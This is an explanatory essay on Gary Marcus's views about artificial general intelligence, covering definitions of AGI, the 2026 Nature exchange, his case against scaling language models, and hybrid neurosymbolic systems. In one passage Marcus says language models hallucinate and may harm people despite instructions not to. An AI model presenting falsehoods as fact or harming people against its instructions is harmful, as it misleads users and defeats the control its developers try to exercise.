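# Gary Marcus on artificial general intelligence as a scientific goal and on language-model hype

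## What Marcus means by AGI and why he thinks it worth pursuing

Gary Marcus, an American psychologist and cognitive scientist, thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a real scientific aim and worth pursuing. He uses the term for AI with flexible, reliable competence across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. He also thinks that nobody has built it and that the people who announce its arrival are spreading hype. His attacks on that hype are closer to a defense of AGI than to opposition to it. Marcus is a professor emeritus at New York University (NYU) and founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that Marcus called this an attempt at "a takeover of a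 scientific question by corporate fiat".

Most of the dispute concerns large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM is a neural network trained to predict text, and developers usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Scaling means improving a model by giving it more data, parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and computing power without changing its basic design. Marcus denies that scaling LLMs will produce AGI. Researchers track progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, but models soon score too high for a benchmark to measure further progress. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) presents Humanity's Last Exam, a set of such questions, and reports that LLMs already scored above 90% on popular older tests.

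### The definition

The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, and it caught on in the 2000s. Marcus published his own definition on 31 May 2022 in an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, which offered Musk a bet on whether AGI would arrive by 2029. He defined AGI as something "flexible and general", with a resourcefulness and reliability "comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind who had helped coin the term in its current use, said he was happy with this definition. Marcus later wrote in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief* that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had said the same.

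Marcus does not think having many uses is enough to make a system AGI. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), he and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at NYU, pointed out that the World Wide Web began as a way to share scientific papers and turned out to have many other uses, though no one thought it was intelligent.

Marcus traces his standard back to Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) identified what experts' informal definitions of human intelligence had in common and turned it into a formal measure for any machine. They summarized it in words: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They had explained the "wide range" in an earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, where they wrote that an intelligent agent must deal with possibilities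 that nobody can wholly anticipate, and that skill in one fixed, known environment does not count. Marcus's "flexible and general" is close to that, but their sentence doesn't include his "reliability" or anything about how the agent works inside. Legg and Hutter score an agent by the rewards it earns, much as an experimenter guides and tests an animal with food.

In 2023 Legg offered a different wording, "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks", and said that such AGI was not far off. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus complained that Legg had lowered the bar. People are bad at multiplying long numbers, he wrote, but nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better than the average person. He argued that an AGI should do what people ask of it, decline what it cannot do, and be able to tell the two apart. Legg had partly anticipated this objection,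 remarking that some people now set the bar so high that most humans would fail to clear it.

Legg has a point about the calculator, since Marcus's definition requires reliability "comparable to" a human's and a calculator is far more reliable than that. Marcus can fairly answer that he did not raise his standard later, because two of the five tests in his 2022 letter already required expert skill. It remains unclear how reliable a machine would have to be, and in how many fields, for him to accept it as AGI.

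### Putting a number on it

Marcus is also one of 33 co-authors on *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which attempts to measure AGI. The paper defines it as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its mental skills. It takes ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists drew up from more than a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and 100% means AGI. The tests are adapted from the sort of tasks psychologists set for people, such as recalling the gist of a story or working out an unstated rule from feedback.

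| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

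GPT-5's individual scores are more informative than its total. It got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia, and they concede that other weightings would be reasonable. The choice makes a large difference to the total. *Coherence-based measure of AGI* rescores the same results with a penalty for uneven abilities and puts GPT-5 at about 24%.

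As of August 2026, the project's website, *A Definition of AGI*, still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% therefore dates from 2025 and does not measure how far AI has come today. The Forrester post also accuses Marcus of abandoning this definition for a harder one, because he answered Huang with ten requirements from a bet, several of which the post considers more like superintelligence. The complaint has some merit, since the definition Marcus signed sets the bar at an educated adult.

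OpenAI's charter defines AGI differently, as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI and Microsoft have also reportedly considered a threshold of $100 billion in profit. Marcus objects that a company could meet the charter's definition by replacing every job one at a time, each with its own specialised program, and end up with nothing general. He also says the iPhone passed the profit threshold long ago. Both objections seem right, but Marcus does not always take account of what follows from them. If a narrow product can earn a fortune, then earnings are a poor guide to generality, and a general machine might earn rather little at first.

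### The exchange in *Nature*

In early February 2026 four researchers at the University of California San Diego published a comment in *Nature*, *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), and answered yes. They were Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields run from philosophy and linguistics to computer science. Their case, which Johnson set out for the university, goes roughly like this:

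1. General intelligence is the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. It takes breadth across many domains and real depth within them.
2. Humans have it, though no human is infallible or masters every field. A machine need not be infallible or universal either, and it need not work like a brain.
3. People infer one another's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. The same evidence should count for machines.
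4. LLMs supply that evidence. In a Turing test, where judges chat by text and guess who is human, judges took GPT-4.5 for a person 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual people. LLMs have also reached gold-medal standard in olympiads and solved PhD-level problems in several fields.
5. So LLMs have general intelligence.

Later that month Marcus replied in the journal's correspondence pages with Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist in Rome, and Valerio Capraro, who studies human behaviour in Milan. The letter was *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026). Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, gave the argument at greater length:

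1. AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including new ones.
2. Benchmarks isolate narrow skills under controlled conditions, and developers increasingly train models on the tests or on material very like them. High scores may not survive a small change in the task.
3. Different processes can produce the same behaviour, so human-like output does not establish human-like capacities.
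4. Outside the tests, current models are brittle, lack persistent goals and depend on people to frame and correct their work.
5. So there is no good evidence that LLMs meet the original standard.

To support the claim about benchmarks, they cite medical studies in which models still answered accurately after researchers removed key information, which suggests that the models had not been using it. The same models became unstable when the cases differed slightly from those in training.

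Quattrociocchi and colleagues illustrate the claim about behaviour with an experiment on pigeons. In 1964 the psychologists Herrnstein and Loveland trained pigeons to tell photographs that contained people from photographs that did not, and the birds could then sort pictures they had never seen. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that this success does not imply abstraction or flexible reasoning beyond the trained setting, although someone who saw only the results might credit a pigeon with the concept of a person. An LLM could likewise match a human's answers through a much shallower process.

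Chen's side can answer this well. We know that the pigeon lacks the richer concept mostly because there are many other things it cannot do, such as answer a question about the person in the picture. The example counts against drawing broad conclusions from narrow behaviour, but Chen and his co-authors draw theirs from behaviour across mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning. If critics still find that insufficient, Chen's side can ask what evidence would be enough. In *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* they describe hypotheses that retreat before each new success as "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".

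Much the same is true of an experiment cited by Quattrociocchi and colleagues, in which people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed, but when there was little evidence, people tended to withhold judgment while the models still gave confident verdicts. Researchers found this real difference in judgment by examining behaviour more closely. Marcus's appeal to Legg and Hutter is awkward here too, because their measure uses only behaviour.

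The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a better case for looking past behaviour in the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. He argues that a look-up table listing a suitable reply to every possible input would perform perfectly without understanding anything. Maudlin grants that such a table might not fit in the visible universe, but his argument only needs it to be possible in principle. He adds that people do use more than behaviour when they judge each other, because they know that the other person is human and isn't reading the answers off a phone. With an LLM, they know instead that engineers trained it on an enormous amount of text, which may have included the answers. This is a strong reason to discount success on familiar questions, but a much weaker reason to discount success on questions that nobody had answered.

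Later events have weakened the reply on that point. In February it discounted AI proofs of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, arguing that the proofs recombined existing techniques and that some of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure. In November 2026 the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is far from obscure, and the automated proof checker Lean accepted the result. Mathematics is only one domain, and its results are unusually easy to check, so the proof does not settle how well AI copes with unfamiliar cases elsewhere.

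Some of the other disagreements are more about the word "general" than about AI. Quattrociocchi and colleagues list autonomous, goal-directed behaviour among the original criteria. Chen's side answers that an oracle that speaks only when consulted could still be intelligent, and Marcus's own 2022 definition does not mention autonomy. The reply also cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add no more than 0.66% to total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital) over ten years. By Marcus's argument about the iPhone, that estimate should not matter much.

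The objection that LLMs are unreliable is harder to dismiss. LLMs hallucinate, meaning they present false statements as fact. Chen and his co-authors respond that humans have false memories too, and that hallucination is becoming rarer. But as one commenter on Daily Nous observed, a philosophy professor can usually say roughly where her knowledge ends, and her mistakes tend to fall there. If a model's mistakes don't follow such a pattern, its users can't tell when to check its answers, even if it makes fewer mistakes. Researchers can measure whether a given model's mistakes follow this pattern.

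### Why he wants it, and on what terms

Marcus wants AGI largely because he wants machines that people can rely on, which is also largely why he distrusts LLMs. In *Rebooting AI: Building Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust* (2019), he and Davis argued that a machine needs common sense, the everyday understanding of objects, people, time and causes, before anyone can trust it in situations its makers did not foresee. Every home is different, as Marcus told Musk, and each has its own safety risks, so experience of typical homes is not enough for a home robot. A person who finds something odd on the kitchen floor can reason about what it might be and how it got there, and on this view a robot with that general ability would be safer.

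Marcus sees some value in LLMs on the way to AGI. At a summit in December 2025 he called them "a dress rehearsal", according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*. He meant that LLMs are not AGI but give people a chance to think about what the world would be like with it.

His support is conditional, in part on progress in alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. At the same event, he said that LLMs hallucinate even when developers tell them not to, and may harm people despite instructions not to. He attributed this to their lack of world models, internal representations of things and their relations that a system can update and reason from, and called for "a much stronger solution". His examples show that instructions don't reliably control LLMs, but this falls short of establishing that no one could ever align one, which is closer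 to what he claimed.

The other condition is regulation from outside the industry, which he argued for at length in *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024). He repeated the point on television in the autumn of 2026, in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). A week later he made it again on Fox Business, where he also called the White House's safety frameworks insufficient (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). These comments were about present-day AI, but if he doesn't trust companies to police today's systems, he is unlikely to trust them to police AGI. He also doesn't want development to be rushed, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

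Other critics of hype think the goal itself is the mistake. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued in 2024 that the pursuit of AGI grew out of utopian ideologies with roots in eugenics, and that engineers cannot properly test a system for safety when it has no defined purpose. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that the term creates an illusion of agreement, encourages bad science and presents choices about values as technical ones. It recommends that researchers pursue many specific goals instead. Marcus shares many of these criticisms, including the contempt for vague definitions and benchmark-chasing, but his remedy is a sharper definition with concrete tests. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would probably answer that a sharper definition only makes the choice of values harder to see. The framework that Marcus signed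 gives them some support, since it acknowledges that its examples are specific to English, that it leaves out physical skill, and that its equal weights are one option among many. Marcus can reply that some useful jobs, such as the household robot's, require a machine to handle what nobody specified in advance, and that pursuing a list of narrow goals will not produce one. That is a good argument for working on general intelligence, though not for making it the goal of the whole field.

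## His argument that scaling language models will not produce AGI

Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks have a weakness which more training will not cure. His targets then were small research models and now they are LLMs, but the argument has kept roughly the same shape:

1. Neural networks of the usual kind generalise well to cases near their training data and poorly to cases far from it.
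2. Scaling widens the region that the training data covers, but the weakness outside that region remains.
3. AGI has to generalise reliably to new cases, and for that a system needs rules that apply to any instance, as well as world models it can reason from.
4. So scaling alone will not produce AGI.

Marcus argues that scaling alone will not produce AGI, so his conclusion would still hold if an AGI turned out to contain a very large LLM. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) accepted that scaling may be "part of the solution".

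### Copying binary numbers

In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) trained a small network to copy ten-digit binary numbers, with one input unit for each digit. He trained it only on even numbers, which in binary always end in 0. It learned to copy those, but when he gave it 1111111111, it output 1111111110. It still failed on odd numbers when he changed the number of layers, the number of units and the learning rate.

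In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he gives a version with four digits:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1010 | 1010 |
| Training | 0100 | 0100 |
| Training | 1110 | 1110 |
| Training | 0000 | 0000 |
| Test, typical human answer | 1111 | 1111 |
| Test, typical network answer | 1111 | 1110 |

The reason lies in backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. After each example it adjusts every connection between two units by this amount:

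change in connection = learning rate × error at the receiving unit × activity of the sending unit

In the training examples, the last input digit is always 0, so the input unit for that digit has an activity of 0 and the connections leading from it never change. The last output digit should also always be 0, so the connections leading into its output unit adjust until the unit gives 0 whatever the input. The error at that unit depends only on its own target, so nothing the network learns about the other three digits carries over to the fourth, even if it copies those three perfectly.

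Marcus points out that 1110 is a reasonable answer, since a 1 had never appeared in the last place. But people give a different answer. They seem to learn a rule, f(x) = x, in which x is a variable that can stand for any number, familiar or not. A network like his learns each column separately. Marcus later told Hoffmann, in *Not on the Best Path*, that "approximating a function is not the same thing as learning a function". Researchers now call the network's problem distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it is later given.

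He found the same failure in language. He trained another network on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", but it did not complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket". By contrast, he and his colleagues found that seven-month-old babies who had listened for two minutes to patterns like "ga na ga" could tell "wo fe wo" from "wo fe fe", although every syllable in the test was new to them.

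The cognitive scientist Jeff Elman, who had designed the type of network in the rose experiment, disputed this argument in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* (1998). He compared the untrained digit to horizontal stripes shown to a cat raised without ever seeing any. The cat's brain fails to develop cells that respond to such stripes, but nobody concludes that cats can't generalise. Babies have also heard many sounds before they enter the laboratory, whereas the network had been trained only on the experiment's material. Elman then showed that a network could predict familiar words in new grammatical roles. In his training sentences "boy" never appeared as the object of a verb, but after 10,000 training steps the network predicted it there, because "boy" was otherwise used like "girl" and other words for people.

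Marcus replied that this was a different kind of generalisation. Elman's network had placed a word in a category it already knew, whereas copying requires a new output for every new input. He had also run an experiment that partly answers the point about the cat. He taught a network to copy all the numbers, odd and even, so that every digit had been both 0 and 1. He then taught it to reverse strings of digits using only even numbers, and it still could not reverse the odd ones.

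That is a good answer for the networks of 1998, but it doesn't prove the same point about LLMs. Marcus's networks had separate connections for each digit or word. An LLM applies the same weights at every position in a text, breaks unfamiliar words into familiar fragments, and has a mechanism called attention that can copy material from earlier in the passage, so it has no trouble with blickets. For LLMs, premise 1 is an empirical claim, and Marcus needs newer evidence for it.

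### Apple's puzzles

He thought he had it in June 2025. An Apple team, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which are LLMs with further training to work through a problem at length before they answer. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues chose four puzzles that they could make harder step by step without changing the rules, and checked every move with a simulator:

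- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue counters in a row swap sides.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

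Ordinary LLMs did as well as the reasoning models or better on easy versions of the puzzles. Reasoning models did better on harder versions, but both kinds scored nearly zero on the hardest. Claude almost always solved Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but almost never with eight, which takes 255. Yet it failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web has few examples of the larger River Crossing puzzles, so the models' training data may have rarely included them. If so, this failure is what premise 1 predicts, though outsiders can't check the training data.

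Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out. Performance did not improve on Hanoi or Checker Jumping, and the collapse came at about the same point. In another, odder result, Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs before its first mistake, but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. A system that followed the algorithm with occasional slips should get about equally far into both.

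Marcus, in *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, said that the study "echoes and amplifies" the argument he had been making since 1998. Critics soon found problems with it. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, made two main complaints:

- **Output limits.** Long solutions might not fit within the amount of text a model can produce, and models sometimes broke off with a remark that they wanted to avoid making the answer too long.
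- **Impossible puzzles.** With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, River Crossing has no solution, yet the Apple team had marked the models as failing.

In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus dismissed this comment as "an error-ridden joke". Lawsen had credited the model Claude Opus with most of the writing and, according to Marcus, later admitted that the comment was a joke. But its second complaint was correct, and the Apple team dropped the impossible cases from a revised version of their paper. They pointed out that the models had already mostly failed at three pairs.

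The first complaint is weaker because Lawsen himself estimated that a solution for twelve discs would fit within the limit, and the models failed at eight or nine. The revised Apple paper adds that with eight discs the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255. Stopping early to save space would explain an unfinished answer but not an illegal move. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested this directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still had trouble at about eight discs.

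Their River Crossing results give Marcus less support. Gemini solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, and struggled only with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. It also handled three pairs, which the models in the Apple study had failed to solve. Performance did collapse, but at different points for different models, and longer puzzles were not always harder.

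Marcus himself raised probably the best objection, that plenty of people also fail at Hanoi with eight discs. He answered that people invented computers to do such things reliably, and that AGI should combine human adaptability with a computer's precision. This is the calculator argument he used against Legg, and it has the same drawback.

By November 2025, a system built around LLMs had solved the twenty-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes the system and notes that the success rate of leading models working alone drops to zero after five or six discs. Models could also write short programs that solve the puzzle. Marcus counts that as a success for hybrid designs, which may or may not be justified.

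### What scaling changes

Marcus's original case for premise 2 was that more examples of the same kind don't help. In 1998 he wrote that a network could learn "an X is an X" for 999 words and still fail on the thousandth. The evidence for LLMs is more mixed. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports an experiment in which models had to carry out a long series of simple steps. All but the smallest did the first step almost perfectly, and all became less accurate as the task went on, but larger models completed many more turns correctly.

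A small gain in accuracy that looks negligible on a short test can multiply the length of task a model can handle by ten. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and it never corrects them. It then has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% the figure is about 690 steps, and at 99.99% about 6,900.

In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus granted that bigger models often do better, but complained that nobody can say in advance how big is big enough. A model that handles six discs gives "the illusion of mastery" and then fails at eight, so its users have to test everything. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on such a model, but it doesn't establish that the weakness is permanent, and premise 2 requires something close to that.

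Marcus had made the broader case in "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", a March 2022 essay for the magazine *Nautilus*. In its central passage, which he quotes in his 2025 article, he argued that researchers had shown steady improvement in how well models predict words, and that this is not the same as comprehension. He also argued there that the "scaling laws", the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power, are only observations that "might not hold forever". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, responded by wishing for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic".

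A year later OpenAI released GPT-4, which made the essay's title look foolish. The title looked better by late 2024, when news outlets reported that bigger training runs were bringing smaller gains, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said that scaling laws were observations, not laws of physics. In February 2025 Marcus read the delay to GPT-5 as an implicit admission by OpenAI that adding chips and data would not be enough. When OpenAI released the model that August, much of the press was disappointed and asked whether progress was ending.

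The journalist Garrison Lovely thinks this was the wrong question. In *Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall* (2026), he argues that each method of improving AI follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep climb and then a plateau. Researchers move to another method as one levels off, and this keeps overall progress steady. Chipmakers did much the same for decades while people predicted the end of Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. In AI, reasoning models arrived at about the time that the gains from size alone seemed to be shrinking.

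The measurements mostly support Lovely's view of the pace of progress. On a capability index kept by the research group Epoch AI, the best OpenAI models went from about 147 in April 2025 to 150 with GPT-5 and almost 159 by March 2026. The evaluator METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. *METR Time Horizons* reports that for recent models this length was doubling about every 3.5 months, compared with an earlier estimate of seven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also found a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models on three of its four measures. The fourth gives models only five attempts at a programming problem and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests developers had not focused on in recent training. Marcus could fairly cite this exception, since it suggests that progress is fastest under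 the conditions developers train for.

Lovely and Marcus are closer on the argument itself than they seem. If progress depends on a series of new methods, then making models bigger was not enough, as Marcus has said all along. In a 2026 conversation with the physicist Brian Greene, World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"*, he said that most of the recent progress had come from "other stuff". He was wrong to suggest, at least by his choice of title, that the field would stall. Lovely's account of successive methods doesn't imply this, and investors who bet on continued progress didn't much need to know which method would produce it.

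Recent figures complicate this further, because progress in pretraining, the oldest method, has sped up again. Pretraining is the first stage of an LLM's training, in which it learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. OpenAI (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published its record of this loss on its own code in November. METR (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. Marcus was therefore right that the laws might not hold, but the loss fell faster than they predict, not slower as he had in mind. Better methods probably contributed to this, as well as size. His other point from 2022 still stands, since a lower loss on code doesn't by itself show that a model can handle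 anything unfamiliar.

### Rules, world models and unfamiliar tasks

Premise 3 combines two claims. The first, that AGI must cope reliably with new cases, more or less follows from Marcus's definition of AGI. The second, that this requires world models and rules over variables, is a theory about how minds work and is easier to dispute.

His favourite illustrations come from games and stories. He told Greene that LLMs have read the rules of chess and a vast number of games but still make illegal moves. Children who read *Harry Potter* work out that people in that world can fly on broomsticks, and they can reason from this without getting confused about the real world. A thirteen-year-old does something similar with every new video game. Marcus said that nobody really knows how to get AI to build such models of a world from what it observes.

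Greene offered a counterexample from his own work. He had led ChatGPT through a problem about universes with strange extra dimensions, much as he would lead a graduate student, and within half an hour it more or less reached a result that he and his colleagues had written up but not yet released. Marcus replied that an expert had guided ChatGPT, and that how well it had absorbed the assumptions of that world was "an empirical question".

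The writer Scott Alexander objected to the theory itself. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, he argues that people don't have neat world models either. They have messy habits of thought that approximate one when things go well, and a machine might get by in the same way. Marcus concedes part of this. In his 2023 slides, *AI isn't over yet nor yet in the right place*, he describes human world models as "imperfect but reasonably reliable". He had also granted in *The Algebraic Mind* that a neural network can contain a rule. For example, a network with one input unit connected to one output unit at strength 1 will copy any number. He claimed that the usual training doesn't find such rules when the examples are limited. A far larger network with far more varied training might still find them, which could be tested by giving it inputs unlike those it was trained on.

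ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, is close to Marcus's video-game example. It tests systems on small, unfamiliar games without instructions. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when the benchmark launched in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored below 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% on the standard setup.

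This counts against premise 3, or at least against the idea that systems built on LLMs can't work out the rules of a new environment. Marcus could repeat his complaint that developers train their models on material like the tests. The 30-point gap between Astra's two scores also shows that results depend a good deal on the software around the model. Even so, if the limitation were fixed, scores probably would not have risen from almost nothing to 70% or more in eight months.

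AI agents do less well on paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests them on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2, which is a large improvement but still means that it falls short on most of the projects.

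In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task, although Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65% when graded against that standard. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. Marcus would expect systems that stay close to their training data to reuse existing ideas. The other two faults look more like poor judgment, and it isn't obvious that rules over variables would fix them.

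Models also still struggle with long chains of steps. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether they can write code for 3D worlds in which one mechanical event sets off the next. Fable 5.1's scores dropped sharply at around five steps, and GPT-6 Astra scored only about a fifth as high on thirteen-step chains as on short ones. Astra's scores fell much less when it ran inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's tool for programming agents.

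## Whether today's AI systems count as language models or as hybrids

Codex CLI lets a model run programs, so a score earned with it is the joint result of a neural network and a symbolic system. A symbolic system is a program that applies explicit rules to symbols, such as a calculator, a code interpreter or a proof checker. Marcus's prediction is about scaling language models alone, so if an LLM with an interpreter succeeds where an LLM alone fails, he can claim the result as support. His critics think he claims too much this way, and judging whether they are right requires a definition of a language model.

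A pure language model here means a neural network that turns text into text with no other program doing any of the reasoning. Neurosymbolic AI, or hybrid AI, combines a neural network with a symbolic system that does part of the work. This definition of a hybrid needs limits, because every neural network runs on ordinary software, which is symbolic, and the words that go into and come out of an LLM are symbols too. The computer scientist Henry Kautz's classification of neurosymbolic designs has a category for models that merely read and write words, and it includes GPT-3. If reading and writing words were enough to make a model a hybrid, there would be no pure language models, and Marcus's prediction about them would not apply to any system.

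Even if scaling alone falls short, hybrids may not be the remedy. Reasoning models improved on earlier LLMs largely through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a network for good answers. This method goes beyond scaling but adds no symbolic system to the finished model, so Marcus needs a separate argument for hybrids.

### The programme of 2020

He gave one in *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020). Its aim was "robust artificial intelligence", which he described as more modest than AGI: a system that applies what it knows to a wide range of problems as systematically and reliably as an ordinary adult. He thought it would take four things:

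1. **A hybrid architecture.** Neural networks are good at learning from large amounts of data, and symbolic systems are good at representing abstractions.
2. **Prior knowledge.** A system needs a large store of knowledge, some of it abstract and causal. For example, if a bottle of liquid breaks, some of the liquid will probably escape, whatever the bottle's size or colour. Marcus expected systems to learn most of this, but not all.
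3. **Reasoning.** The system has to draw conclusions from that knowledge.
4. **Cognitive models.** This is another name for world models. A video game has a simple one, which tracks each character's location, health and possessions and changes as the player acts.

Marcus defines symbol manipulation by four ingredients. In the equation y = x + 2, x is a variable, 3 is a possible instance, setting x to 3 is a binding, and addition is an operation. His 1998 copying network had no operation that worked for every number.

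His main example in 2020 was GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. He told it that six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, and it gave the number of frogs as seventeen. He wrote that systems that did not reason over structured models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2". Today's LLMs solve the frog problem easily. Either they have acquired something like the world models he asked for, or his requirement was wrong, or symbolic tools are supplying what the LLMs lack.

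### Four cases

The simplest case is a model that answers unaided. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, without tools or internet access. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, in two sessions of four and a half hours, under the rules for human contestants. A critic of Marcus would conclude that a pure language model can reason through unfamiliar problems, and the critic has the better argument here, because Marcus's theory is about what a network can't do without symbolic machinery, and this one had none to use while it worked. A defender would say that OpenAI had done more than scale the model, and that symbolic checkers may have marked some of its practice problems.

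A model that calls a code interpreter is much closer to what Marcus recommended. It can solve the Tower of Hanoi by writing a short program with a variable for the number of discs, and the interpreter then makes every move correctly. A defender of Marcus would point to the Apple study, in which models made mistakes when they had to write out the moves themselves. A critic would reply that the network did the harder part, since a program that works for any number of discs is a rule over a variable, and the interpreter would have run a wrong program in the same way. Marcus deserves credit for saying that networks would need help with reliable execution, but he also said that they lacked the abstraction, which the network supplied in this case by writing the general rule.

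A system is harder to classify when its symbolic part is used only in training. For example, a developer can have a model write thousands of proofs in the language of the proof checker Lean, train it to produce more of the kind Lean accepts, and then release it without Lean. The defender would call this a hybrid method because the symbolic system guided the training, and it also counts as a hybrid in Kautz's classification. The critic would compare the model to a student who learned from an answer key and then sat the exam without it. If the model does well on new problems, the ability is in the network. This is a serious problem for the claim that networks need symbolic machinery, though Marcus could still argue that this kind of training only works where a checker exists.

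Finally, a model may write a proof and have Lean check it. If Lean checks it only once, at the end, Lean verifies the proof but doesn't help the model find it. OpenAI worked roughly this way in August 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The model first found the arguments, for roughly $2,000 across all ten problems, and later put them into Lean. If the model instead submits a draft, reads Lean's error messages and tries again, Lean helps guide the search, and the case resembles that of the code interpreter.

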